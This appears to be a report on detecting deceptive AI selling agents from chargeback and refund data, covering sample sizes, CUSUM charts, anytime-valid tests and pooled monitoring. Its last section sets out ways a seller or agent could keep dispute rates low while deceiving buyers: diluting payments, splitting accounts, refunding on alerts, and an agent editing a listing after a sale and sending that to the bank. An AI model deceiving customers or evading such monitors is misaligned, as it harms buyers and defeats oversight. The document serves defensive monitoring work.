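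The figures for remote restaurant and travel sales are doubtful. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan warn that these figures may reflect a few unusual processors. In their data, restaurants had 136 fraud chargebacks per 10,000 remote sales. Records from the prepaid card company NetSpend gave a fraud rate of only 7, even though those records counted losses borne by anyone, not just merchants.

The study also predates most US shops' move to chip cards, which make fraud at the counter harder and may push criminals towards online sales. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) reports mixed evidence of this shift. Fraud chargebacks on remote sales rose in some trades but fell for the sample as a whole. The researchers attribute the fall to having too few remote sales in their data, since overall remote fraud was rising. The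 older table is therefore a better guide to which shops have more chargebacks than to how many they should expect in 2026.

The CFPB provides newer totals, but they are by value and not broken down by trade. US credit card holders disputed $9.8 billion of charges in 2024, and $5.9 billion of that ended in chargebacks. Purchases totaled $3.6 trillion, so about 0.27% of spending was disputed and about 0.16% was charged back. If the dispute totals cover only the eight issuers that supplied the data, the true shares are higher. About 40% of the disputed money was never charged back, so comparing one shop's disputes with another's chargebacks would be misleading.

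Surveys can produce much higher rates. Payments Industry Intelligence's *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity* reports that "fraud by order" rose from 3.0% to 3.5% in the 2026 merchant survey. The 3.5% figure is more than 20 times the rate of fraud chargebacks on remote sales in the Kansas City data. Merchants can classify an order as fraudulent without receiving a chargeback, so a monitor that used 3.5% as its normal dispute rate could miss a serious problem.

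### Why refund rates are ambiguous

A refund rate depends on how many buyers want their money back and how many of them the shop agrees to refund. The table shows five invented shops with 1,000 sales each.

| Shop | Refund requests | Refunds paid | Refund rate | Share of requests paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes back any lamp without questions | 52 | 50 | 5% | 96% |
| Sells lamps that break | 55 | 50 | 5% | 91% |
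| Lies in its listings and pays buyers who threaten to call the bank | 200 | 50 | 5% | 25% |
| Has satisfied customers | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Ignores most complaints | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

Three very different shops have a refund rate of 5%, and the two shops at 1% could easily be the best and the worst for customers. The share of refund requests that a shop pays is more informative, but it doesn't distinguish the generous shop from the one that sells fragile lamps. To tell them apart, the monitor needs to read the buyers' reasons directly from the inbox.

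A seller that pays a low share of refund requests may be honest. Payments Industry Intelligence describes a survey in which 61% of merchants reported an increase in refund or policy abuse, most often false claims that goods had not arrived. An honest shop that checks such claims will refuse some of them. The monitor can read a sample of refusals to see whether the agent had evidence for each, such as a delivery photograph.

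Refund rates also depend on what a shop sells. People who buy clothes online often order two sizes and return one, so a clothes shop can have a high refund rate even when nothing is wrong. The same rate at the lamp shop would need an explanation.

### When the buyer is also an AI agent

Buyers have begun to use AI agents, which creates new reasons for disputes. According to *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026), agents in a shopper's browser could previously search a Shopify store and fill a cart but not complete the purchase. On 28 September 2026, Shopify began allowing them to change the delivery address, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. Merchants didn't have to switch anything on, so the lamp shop's operator may not know that AI agents place some of the shop's orders.

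The share of shopping that involves agents still seems small. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that 2.5% of searches at the British retailer John Lewis came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

The same article covers a warning from six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) that the technology was moving faster than consumer protections. The banks said customers feared an agent might buy the wrong thing or spend too much. They also warned that agents could steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection, which could keep some deceptive sales out of the dispute record.

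If a buyer asks for one lamp under $50 and the shopping agent orders four, the buyer may dispute the charge even though the lamp shop did nothing wrong. Chargeflow, another company that sells dispute services, says in *User Consent in Agentic Payments* that such cases use the standard reason codes, and lists Visa's codes for remote fraud, cancelled recurring payments and goods not as described. A monitor could therefore mistake a shopping agent's error for a stolen card, a hidden subscription or a false listing, depending on what the buyer told the bank.

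Perhaps no one in the payment chain has a full record of what the buyer wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks, in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), how a merchant can prove authorisation when the cardholder didn't make the payment personally. Another law firm, Goodwin, says in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that US law does not settle whether the shopper or the agent's provider bears the loss. That depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

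PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that Shopify began giving merchants more evidence for these cases on 25 November. According to Chargeflow, since 24 October Visa has also counted a buyer's earlier purchases at more than one merchant under Compelling Evidence 3.0. This procedure can remove a fraud report from the VAMP ratio, so some merchants' ratios may improve without any change in how they treat customers.

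Banks may also discourage some claims. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that large US banks have told customers they could have to pay for their agents' errors. Some customers will then accept the loss. Others may not mention the agent and say they never authorised the payment, which would make the dispute look like card theft.

It is too early to measure how the September change has affected dispute rates at Shopify stores, because the first orders placed under it will not reach the usual 120-day deadline until late January 2027. In the meantime, an operator that can identify agent-made orders should count them separately. If disputes are high only among those orders, shopping agents may be making mistakes, or the selling agent may have written listings that mislead software more easily than people. Reading the listing as it stood when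 the order was placed should help show which happened.

AI can also help buyers dispute charges. The CFPB lists this among the uses of AI tools for personal finance but doesn't estimate how many disputes the tools produce. If they spread, ordinary disputes will probably increase, as will disputes over deceptions as small as the unpaid $3.50 refund. A monitor could then see a sudden rise in disputes over unpaid refunds even though the shop had been withholding them all along.

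Image generators make some false refund claims easier, since a buyer can produce a convincing photograph of a crack that doesn't exist. They help less with the most common abuse in the merchant survey, falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, because that claim doesn't need a photograph.

### Comparing like with like

Whether a chargeback rate looks high can depend on which merchants it is compared with. An online shop with 20 chargebacks per 10,000 sales has 12 times the Kansas City average for all merchants, but its rate is close to the 19 per 10,000 for remote sales by department and clothing stores.

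Expensive purchases are also disputed more often. The average Visa or Mastercard sale in the Kansas City data was $56, but the average chargeback was $222. Part of this gap comes from expensive industries such as travel, but buyers also have more reason to dispute a large charge. A furniture shop selling $900 sofas should therefore expect a higher dispute rate than one selling $40 lamps, even if their agents are equally honest.

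The comparison shops should sell in the same countries, because buyers' legal rights and banks' procedures vary by country. They should also deliver in the same way. A downloaded file can't be lost in transit, and a lamp that customers collect from a counter is much less likely to lead to a "not received" claim than one sent by post.

Splitting disputes by reason can reveal a problem that the total hides. In this invented example, all figures are disputes per 10,000 sales.

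| Reason | Similar shops | Lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | 15 | 9 |
| Not received | 6 | 18 |
| Not as described | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 36 |

The lamp shop's rate of missing orders is three times that of similar shops, but a low rate of card fraud partly hides this. Its total dispute rate is only 20% above theirs, which wouldn't worry many operators. Splitting disputes by type leaves fewer in each group, so chance has a larger effect on each comparison.

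Merchants can now often see more than the reason code. Since March 2026, merchants using Shopify's payment service have been able to read the bank's explanation of why it opened a chargeback, when the bank supplies one, according to Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026). A monitor can use these memos to distinguish a complaint that a lamp arrived cracked from a complaint that a lamp sold as brass was made of something else.

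The definition of the rate has to stay the same as well. Shopify's *Updated Chargeback Rate Calculation* explains that from 28 January the company's figure includes disputes settled through Visa's automatic refund service. For a shop with 1,000 sales, 4 standard chargebacks and 3 disputes settled that way, the new definition would raise the rate from 0.4% to 0.7% with no change in its customers or its agent.

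A close comparison can also hide deception if the other shops deceive customers too. In a trade where hidden subscriptions are common, an agent that hides them will have an ordinary dispute rate. The same problem arises if many of the comparison shops use the same AI model, since they may all mislead customers in similar ways. Including some shops with human staff, or the operator's own sales from before the agent took over, makes it easier to notice a problem shared by the whole group.

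## How many sales does it take to tell a deceptive agent from an unlucky one?

An honest shop with an ordinary dispute rate of 0.5% can expect 5 disputes in 1,000 sales, but by chance it may have 2 or 9. A monitor needs a rule for deciding when a count is too high to attribute to bad luck. About a thousand sales are enough to detect deception that nearly triples the dispute rate, but detecting a small rise can take tens of thousands.

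In the simplest model, every sale has the same chance of a dispute, independent of the others. The number of disputes then follows a binomial distribution. When disputes are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same probabilities and requires only the expected number of disputes.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 10 disputes in 1,000 sales. An honest shop reaches 10 about 3% of the time, causing a false alarm. A shop whose agent has pushed the rate up to 1.4% averages 14 disputes, but about 11% of the time it has 9 or fewer and the monitor misses it. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a problem of that size, is therefore about 89%. Raising the threshold to 12 disputes cuts false alarms to about 0.5% but increases missed cases to about 26%. The monitor needs more sales to reduce both.

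### The sample size

A reasonable standard is a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and a power of 80%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency, gives a formula based on the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

N = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

In this formula, p₀ is the ordinary dispute rate and p₁ is the rate the monitor is meant to detect. The values z₁ = 2.326 and z₂ = 0.842 correspond to the 1% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. For a rise from 0.5% to 1.4%, the part in square brackets is (0.164 + 0.099) ÷ 0.009, or 29.2. Its square gives the number of sales needed, about 854. These sales must be old enough for nearly all their disputes to have arrived.

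The formula is only an approximation. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, define the exact sample size as the smallest one at which the binomial probabilities themselves give the required power. The exact figures are higher:

| | To detect 1.4% | To detect 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 854 | about 13,700 |
| With NIST's correction for whole numbers | 965 | about 14,200 |
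| Exact calculation | 1,054 | 14,574 |
| Disputes that trigger the alarm (exact) | 12 | 94 |

The approximation is least accurate when few disputes are expected. An honest shop expects only 4.3 disputes in 854 sales, and NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* suggests using the normal approximation only when the expected number is at least 5. The binomial distribution is lopsided at such low counts, so high totals are more common than the normal approximation implies. With 854 sales, an alarm at 10 disputes would be false 1.2% of the time, which is over the limit. The monitor therefore has to wait for an eleventh dispute, which reduces the power to 65%. At 0.7%, the expected counts are much larger, and the exact figure is only 6% above the approximation.

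Adding a few sales can reduce the power, because the alarm level must be a whole number of disputes. With 1,100 sales, the alarm level rises from 12 disputes to 13, and the power falls from 80% to about 77%. SAS, a statistical software company, calls this a "sawtooth" pattern and recommends checking nearby sample sizes before choosing one.

Detecting a rate of 0.7% takes about 14 times as many sales as detecting 1.4%, because halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of sales needed. That number varies widely across the invented deceptions from earlier, each of which affects a fifth of buyers. The first two figures below are exact, and the others come from the formula.

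| What the agent does | Disputes per 1,000 sales | Matured sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sells lamps that never arrive | 73 | 58 |
| Hides a monthly charge | 32 | 209 |
| Promises a $3.50 refund and keeps it | 8 | about 7,000 |
| Falsely calls a cotton shirt organic | 6 | about 65,000 |

### How long the monitor has to wait

How long this takes depends on how much the agent sells:

| Monthly sales | To detect 1.4% | To detect 0.7% |
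|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 months | 24 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 3 months |

The last of these sales then need up to four more months to mature. That adds little to the small shop's 21 months, but it is most of the large shop's wait, and the large shop's agent can make 20,000 more sales in the meantime. The large shop can save time by using more sales at a younger age. If 40% of disputes arrive within 30 days, about 2,600 sales of that age give as much information as 1,054 mature ones, so the monitor could have an answer in about six or seven weeks.

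The small shop can't take that shortcut. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 came out five months apart, so an operator who keeps up with new models would replace the agent's model several times in 21 months. The test's data would then come from a mixture of models.

More sales also can't correct a wrong estimate of the ordinary rate. A test that detects a rate of 0.7% with 80% power will raise an alarm at 80% of honest shops whose ordinary rate is 0.7%. The monitor has to know the ordinary rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point before running a test this sensitive.

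### How often an alarm is right

When few agents are deceptive, most alarms can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose a payment processor tests 10,000 agents, 100 of which are deceptive enough to have a dispute rate of 1.4%. The test catches 80 of those 100, but it also raises an alarm for 1% of the 9,900 honest agents, which is 99. So 80 of the 179 alarms are right, or about 45%.

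This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and the answer depends heavily on how common deception is. About 90% of alarms are correct if 1 agent in 10 is deceptive, but only about 7% are correct if 1 in 1,000 is. Nobody has published the true share for selling agents, so the 45% figure is an illustration.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through a harsher case from computer security, in which a network produces a million log entries a day and only 20 come from break-ins. Even a detector that never misses one of those 20 needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms otherwise.

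With a stricter test that has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the processor would wrongly flag only about 10 honest agents, and 89% of its alarms would be right. Keeping the power at 80% would take about 1,240 sales per agent instead of 854, by the normal approximation. A busy shop would make the extra sales in days, but the small lamp shop would need almost eight more months.

A second signal can also help tell deceptive agents from unlucky ones without more sales. Suppose the processor buys something from each of the 179 flagged agents and then asks for a refund it is owed. If 80% of deceptive agents fail this check and 5% of honest ones do, 64 deceptive agents and about 5 honest ones fail. An agent that fails both tests has about a 93% chance of being deceptive. But the two tests together catch only 64 of the 100 deceptive agents. A flagged agent that passes the refund check still has about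 a 15% chance of being deceptive, far above the original 1%.

The improvement to 93% depends on the two signals going wrong for different reasons. Complaints in the shop's inbox would be a weaker second signal, because a courier that loses parcels causes both complaints and disputes at an honest shop. If half of the 99 wrongly flagged agents also had many complaints, only about 56% of the agents with both signals would be deceptive.

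Undetected deception can make the test's false-alarm rate look higher than it is. In *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Tittelfitz (2023) found that the measured rate can be up to 190% too high when fraud cases are labeled "legitimate". Suppose 50 of the processor's 100 deceptive agents are on record as honest. The test flags 40 of them, and the processor counts those 40 as false alarms, which brings its measured false-alarm rate to 1.4%. If it responds by requiring more disputes before it flags an agent, it will miss more deceptive agents.

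### Why checking every day raises false alarms

The sample sizes above assume that the monitor checks the dispute count once, after a number of sales chosen in advance. A real monitor is more likely to check it every morning, and each extra check raises the probability of flagging an honest agent that has been unlucky.

If the monitor repeats the 1% test after every sale, a dispute on the first sale will set it off, because an honest shop has only a 0.5% chance of that. Over the first 1,054 sales, an honest shop has roughly a 5% chance of at least one alarm. If the monitor never stops checking, a false alarm is eventually certain.

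Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s against collecting data until the result is significant, which one of them called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

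In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test that updates a running score of the evidence after every observation. It stops as soon as the score is high enough to conclude that there is a problem or low enough to conclude that there isn't. If the observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). In the 1.4% example, Wald's test would need roughly 400 sales to clear an honest agent and 600 to catch a deceptive one. But the test ends once it clears an agent, so it would miss deception that starts later, for instance after a change of model or instructions.

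### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps going. Lecture slides by Bourazas trace it to E. S. Page's 1954 paper *Continuous inspection schemes*. For a monitor looking for a rise from 0.5% to 1.4%, it works like this:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add 1.03 for each sale that ends in a dispute, and subtract 0.009 for each sale that doesn't.
3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
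4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 5.

The amounts in step 2 measure how strongly each outcome points to the higher rate. A dispute is 2.8 times as likely at 1.4% as at 0.5%, and the natural logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03. A sale without a dispute is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it counts a little in the agent's favour. It takes about 113 undisputed sales to cancel out a single dispute, while six disputes within about 130 sales trigger the alarm.

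The floor at zero in step 3 prevents a year of honest sales from offsetting months of deception. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the floor lets the chart detect a decline quickly even after a run of good results.

An honest shop will eventually set off a CUSUM too, so the monitor chooses the alarm level by how long it is willing to go between false alarms. With an alarm level of 5, the averages are approximately as follows:

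| True dispute rate | Sales before an alarm | At 50 sales a month | At 5,000 sales a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (honest) | 50,000 | 84 years | 10 months |
| 0.7% | 7,900 | 13 years | 7 weeks |
| 1.4% | 800 | 16 months | 5 days |

With the same setting, the large shop gets a false alarm about every ten months and the small shop almost never gets one. The large shop could use a higher alarm level, since a few hundred extra sales would take it only a day or two.

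### Tests that stay valid at any time

Some monitors need a firmer guarantee, for example because an alarm will close the operator's account. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the monitor looks. Ramdas and colleagues explain them as a bet against the claim that the agent is honest:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of $1.
2. After each dispute, multiply the stake by 2.8.
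3. After each sale without a dispute, multiply it by 0.991.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches $100.

If the shop's dispute rate really is 0.5%, the bet is fair. On average, each sale multiplies the stake by 0.005 × 2.8 + 0.995 × 0.991, which rounds to 1. Under Ville's inequality, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. The monitor can therefore check every minute, stop at any time and resume later without exceeding a 1% chance of a false alarm.

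An agent with a dispute rate of 1.4% from the start would trigger this alarm after about 900 sales on average, slightly later than with the CUSUM. The test is much slower if the agent begins honestly. After 2,000 honest sales, the stake has typically shrunk to about $0.0004, and if the dispute rate then rises to 1.4%, the stake takes roughly 2,300 more sales to reach $100. The monitor could start a new bet every month, but each bet would have its own 1% chance of a false alarm.

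*E-detectors* (2022) combines the two approaches. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the method runs a separate bet for each time the agent's conduct might have changed. It guarantees a minimum average time before a false alarm, as CUSUM users would want. It can also spread its bets over several possible dispute rates, which helps because a monitor rarely knows in advance whether deception will raise the rate to 0.7% or 7%.

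For most operators, a CUSUM is the better everyday tool, because a false alarm means only an hour spent reading customer emails. The anytime-valid test suits a single decision about one version of an agent, and each new version needs a new bet.

### Pooling agents that share a model

A model developer or payment company may be able to combine sales from many shops. Suppose 100 lamp shops run on the same AI model, each makes 50 sales a month, and a fault in the model raises every shop's dispute rate to 1.4%. One shop would take 21 months to collect 1,054 sales, while all 100 together would take about six days.

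But one bad shop can go unnoticed in the pooled total. Suppose 99 of the 100 agents are honest and one, on its operator's instructions, never ships a fifth of its orders. That shop has a dispute rate of 7.3%, but it raises the pooled rate only from 0.50% to 0.57%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 110,000 sales, or 22 months of pooled data. Detecting the problem from the bad shop's own record would take 58 sales, or a little over a month.

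A monitor should therefore run both tests, but testing 100 shops separately makes a false alarm more likely. If all 100 are honest and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one shop will be flagged.

Health regulators in England have faced this problem on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could run around 200,000 CUSUMs of hospital deaths at once. The regulator could not expect to avoid every false alert, so it tried to keep them below 10% of all alerts. To do this, it raised an alert only when a result had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by luck. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. In 2009–10, about 30% of the mortality alerts that the regulator handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

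A bad record that isn't due to luck can still have an innocent explanation. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a study that applied CUSUMs to 1,009 doctors, 12 of whom set off the alarm. One was Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Similarly, a selling agent might have many disputes because its shop sells fragile goods or ships to a country with unreliable post.

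The monitor can allow for some of these differences by giving each shop, or even each sale, its own expected dispute rate. The pooled test would then compare the total number of disputes with the total expected from those rates.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues also compare each hospital with its own past and with other hospitals. Comparing an agent with its own past can expose a new fault that the whole group shares, but not deception that began on the agent's first day.

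An agent's own history can mislead in another way if the baseline is short. One English hospital trust had 37 cases of a drug-resistant infection in one year and 23 in the next, and the government based its targets on the 23. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target each time, although these counts were close to the original 37. An operator who uses one month with unusually few disputes as the baseline could accuse an agent of getting worse when its disputes have only returned to their normal level.

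### When disputes come in clusters

All these calculations assume that one dispute doesn't make another more likely. In practice, a faulty batch of lamps can cause a dozen disputes, and a criminal with a list of stolen cards may use many of them at the same shop on the same day.

Disputes that arrive in clusters can cause far more false alarms. Suppose an honest shop averages a 0.5% dispute rate, but its disputes always arrive in groups of four. In 1,054 sales it would average about 1.3 groups, and three groups are enough to reach the alarm level of 12. The chance of three or more groups is about 15%, compared with a 0.8% chance of reaching the alarm level if disputes were independent. A CUSUM or anytime-valid test that assumes independence has the same weakness, so its 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

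Spiegelhalter and colleagues measure how much more the results vary than chance would explain. They score each hospital by dividing the gap between its observed and expected results by the gap that chance would typically produce. They then pull in the most extreme scores, so that the hospitals they are trying to catch don't distort the average, and average the squares of the scores. An average near 1 means chance explains the variation. The groups of four would produce an average of 4, which means the monitor should double the distance between the expected count and the alarm level. To keep the same power, it would need about four times as many sales, or roughly 4,200 instead of 1,054.

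This correction works if clusters are the only problem. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that hospital data usually fitted another pattern better, in which each hospital has its own lasting rate for unmeasured reasons. If honest shops differ this way, extra sales eventually stop helping. Suppose their true rates are spread around 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. About 1 honest shop in 44 then has a true rate of 0.7% or more, so even after a million sales we could not tell whether a shop at 0.7% was deceptive or one of these honest shops.

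Pooling makes clusters of disputes harder to handle, because a courier strike can hit all 100 lamp shops in the same week. The monitor could count all disputes from one strike, bad batch or card attack as a single event, but it should find the cause first. Counting all the disputes over a false listing as one event would hide the deception.

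## Could an agent keep its dispute rate low while still deceiving customers?

Yes, and it may not have to do anything to keep the rate low, because most deceived customers never dispute the charge. Krebs on Security (2010), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, examined records from a gang that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Of more than 2,000 victims in one wave of sales, only 367 asked their bank or the sellers for their money back. In a second wave, 163 of 1,678 victims (just under 10%) disputed the sale.

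If 10% of deceived buyers file disputes and the ordinary dispute rate is 0.5%, an agent can deceive one customer in ten before its dispute rate reaches 1.5%. Banking apps have probably made disputes more common since 2010, but even if 20% of deceived buyers filed them, the agent could deceive one customer in twenty before reaching that rate.

Some human sellers have pushed the figure lower still. Their methods fall into four groups, according to what they change.

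| What changes | What the record looks like | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The count of disputes | Few disputes, but many early refunds | Count refunds and complaints together with disputes |
| The count of sales | Many tiny payments that nobody disputes | Rates by value and per customer |
| The account that receives the disputes | Several accounts with modest totals, or one bad seller among many good ones | Totals per operator |
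| Customers' willingness to dispute | Few disputes, but many complaints elsewhere | Complaints, and a survey of buyers |

Most of the public evidence about these methods comes from lawsuits, and the best documented is the case against Chargebacks911.

### The Chargebacks911 case

In 2023, the FTC and Florida sued Chargebacks911, a company that contests chargebacks for merchants, and its co-founders, Gary Cardone and Monica Eaton. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) alleged that they had misled banks about individual disputes and helped merchants artificially lower their chargeback rates.

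The misleading evidence mostly concerned subscriptions that began with a free trial. A merchant can contest such a dispute by showing the bank a checkout page on which the buyer accepted the terms. Chargebacks911 allegedly took its screenshots from the page that the merchant had registered with its own bank, even when the buyer had paid on a different one. The registered page of one client, AH Media, had a box that buyers ticked to accept the subscription, but the page where customers bought had neither the box nor any subscription terms. The complaint also alleged that Chargebacks911 edited some screenshots to add terms and had a policy of leaving out web addresses.

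The FTC had sued three of Chargebacks911's major clients over deceptive subscriptions. The company contested more than 47,000 chargebacks for Apex Capital, 41,000 for F9 Advertising, and 77,000 for AH Media and a related company. These clients also spread their sales over many accounts. Chargebacks911 handled disputes from more than 400 AH Media accounts, registered to nearly 100 companies. Apex Capital had nearly 300 accounts and F9 Advertising more than 220.

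From 2013 to 2019, Chargebacks911 also sold a service called Value-Added Promotions. It used prepaid gift cards to run small payments, such as $1.95, through a merchant's account. Officially these were promotional credits for customers, but few customers claimed them. According to an internal manual, the purpose was "to reduce or dilute the chargeback ratio". More than 30 merchants used the service, which produced over four million payments and brought Chargebacks911 more than $6 million. In a 2016 email, Cardone claimed that it had got one large client out of a card network's monitoring programme.

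Chargebacks911 called the accusations "factually and legally wrong". It said it supplied software and had no duty to check what merchants entered, and it compared itself to the tax program TurboTax and the document-signing service DocuSign. The complaint alleges that the company's own staff took the screenshots, marked them up and added statements that customers had agreed to the terms, which is hard to reconcile with that comparison. The company didn't mention the small payments in its response.

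The parties settled later that year. According to the FTC's announcement, the order bars the defendants from contesting chargebacks for certain high-risk clients and from using techniques like Value-Added Promotions to help clients evade monitoring. The defendants also had to pay Florida $150,000, at most 2.5% of the alleged earnings from the small payments. Finextra's *FTC bars Chargebacks911 from working with certain high-risk clients* quotes the company as saying the settlement was "not an admission of wrongdoing".

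No court ruled on the allegations. The complaint's best-supported claims are about the small payments, because it quotes emails and training documents that describe the payments' purpose. Its claim that banks wrongly rejected many buyers' disputes is weaker, because it is an inference from the screenshots and the complaint doesn't count the cases.

### Extra payments that nobody disputes

The US Justice Department says that fraudsters often mix unauthorised charges with many low-value payments to lower their chargeback rate. An indictment described by the department alleges that one group used the same method with bank debits, taking tiny debits from accounts it funded itself, which reduced the share of its debits that banks returned.

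Comparing the dispute rate by value with the rate by count can reveal the distortion. Suppose a shop makes 10,000 sales of $50 and buyers dispute 200 of them, so both rates are 2%. If someone then adds 10,000 payments of $1 that nobody disputes, the rate by count falls to 1%, while the rate by value falls only to about 1.96%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes per payment | 2% | 1% |
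| Disputed share of the money taken | 2% | 1.96% |
| Disputes per $50 sale | 2% | 2% |
| Average payment | $50 | $25.50 |

The extra payments barely change the dispute rate by value because they add only $10,000 to sales of $500,000. Halving that rate would take another $500,000 of undisputed payments, which would be expensive to process and hard to hide. Visa and Mastercard calculate their main ratios from counts, so the $1 payments could bring this shop below a 1.5% limit.

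An honest shop that starts selling $1 light bulbs can produce the same figures. In both cases, the monitor can correct for the small payments by calculating a separate dispute rate for each price range, which leaves the rate for $50 lamps at 2%. It can then check whether the small payments are genuine by seeing whether each one led to a delivery. An agent would also need money to pay its own shop, so those payments should appear in the operator's spending records.

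When an agent charges customers repeatedly, the monitor should measure the share of customers who dispute a charge. Suppose an agent hides a $40 monthly charge from 1,000 buyers and collects it for six months. If 60 of them each dispute one payment, the shop has 60 disputes on 6,000 payments, a rate of 1% by both number and value, but 6% of customers have disputed a charge. The rate per payment is lower even without invented payments. The monitor should count only customers who bought something themselves, because Chargebacks911 allegedly attached a customer's name to each of its small payments.

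### Disputes spread over many accounts

Splitting sales between accounts can keep each account below a card network's minimum count of fraud reports and disputes, though it doesn't lower the dispute rate. A seller with 100,000 Visa sales and 2,000 fraud reports and disputes has a ratio of 2% and breaches the merchant limit. If the seller divides this business equally between ten accounts, each still has a ratio of 2% but only 200 fraud reports and disputes, far below the minimum of 1,500.

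Adding the accounts together reveals a company's overall chargeback rate. The FTC did this for AH Media's US accounts and found a rate of more than 6% over two years. Apex Capital's rate was above 3% over three years, even though it also used the small payments.

It is hard to tell which accounts belong together. In a case against the online seller I Works, the FTC's *First Amended Complaint* (2013) alleged that the defendants set up companies with no staff or offices to open new accounts after banks closed the old ones, and that they also renamed their products. Matching owners' names would miss many of these links, so a payment company has to compare products, customer service numbers and the bank accounts that receive the money. F9 Advertising sold a single face cream through nearly 200 accounts, and a search by product would have found them.

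An AI agent usually can't open a payment account without the operator's identity documents, so the operator is the more likely source of this distortion. A monitor working for the model developer therefore can't rely on the operator's list of accounts, but it can compare the number of orders in the agent's logs with the number of payments in the accounts it can see. If the agent sent out 5,000 lamps and those accounts contain 3,000 payments, buyers paid for the other 2,000 outside those accounts.

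A seller's high dispute rate can also go unnoticed when its sales are pooled with those of other sellers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) concerns Paddle, a company that processed payments for thousands of software sellers through accounts in its own name. One of these sellers, PC Vark, sold bogus programs for diagnosing computer faults. Its monthly chargeback rate exceeded 1% in 16 of 17 months and at one point passed 7%. In July 2018, Paddle's chief executive told the board that the platform could "absorb the higher chargeback rate" because processors and card companies looked only at the total.

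PC Vark sold so much that the combined total still revealed a problem. Visa and Stripe both warned Paddle about disputes on its accounts, yet Paddle continued to process PC Vark's sales until January 2019. The FTC (2025) announced that Paddle would pay $5 million to settle the case. Mastercard's plan to monitor individual shops on shared accounts matters because a card network can't separate one seller's disputes from the total unless the platform identifies each seller.

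### Disputes that never reach the record

Pre-dispute services alert a merchant to a buyer's claim in time to refund the buyer before the claim becomes a chargeback. Honest merchants use these alerts too, and the buyer gets the money back quickly. According to the FTC, Paddle refunded buyers as soon as it received an alert, which hid the true dispute rates of individual sellers from card networks and acquirers.

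The monitor can also count bank complaints that the shop refunded before they became chargebacks. Suppose a shop has 2,000 sales, and 50 buyers complain to their banks. The shop refunds 40 of them after an alert, so only 10 chargebacks remain. Its chargeback rate is 0.5%, but 2.5% of sales led to a complaint at a bank. Adding refunds that followed a complaint to the shop makes the count more complete, as long as the monitor counts each sale only once and leaves out buyers who just changed their minds.

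Contesting disputes affects how many the merchant loses, but not its dispute rate. AI agents now do this work. PYMNTS's *Maverick Payments Integrates Findustry AI Agent to Automate Chargeback Rebuttals* (2026) describes one that collects evidence from the merchant's systems, interprets the card network's requirements, and writes and submits the reply. This could help an honest shop with too few staff to answer false claims. But it also means a merchant may win more disputes because its paperwork has improved, rather than its treatment of customers. Counting disputes when they are opened avoids this problem.

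The same agent may write the shop's listings and its replies to banks. Chargebacks911 could argue that it depended on information from its clients, but a selling agent has direct access to the page the buyer saw. If it can also edit that page, it could correct a misleading listing after the sale and send the corrected version to the bank as evidence. The monitor needs its own dated copies of the checkout page to detect this.

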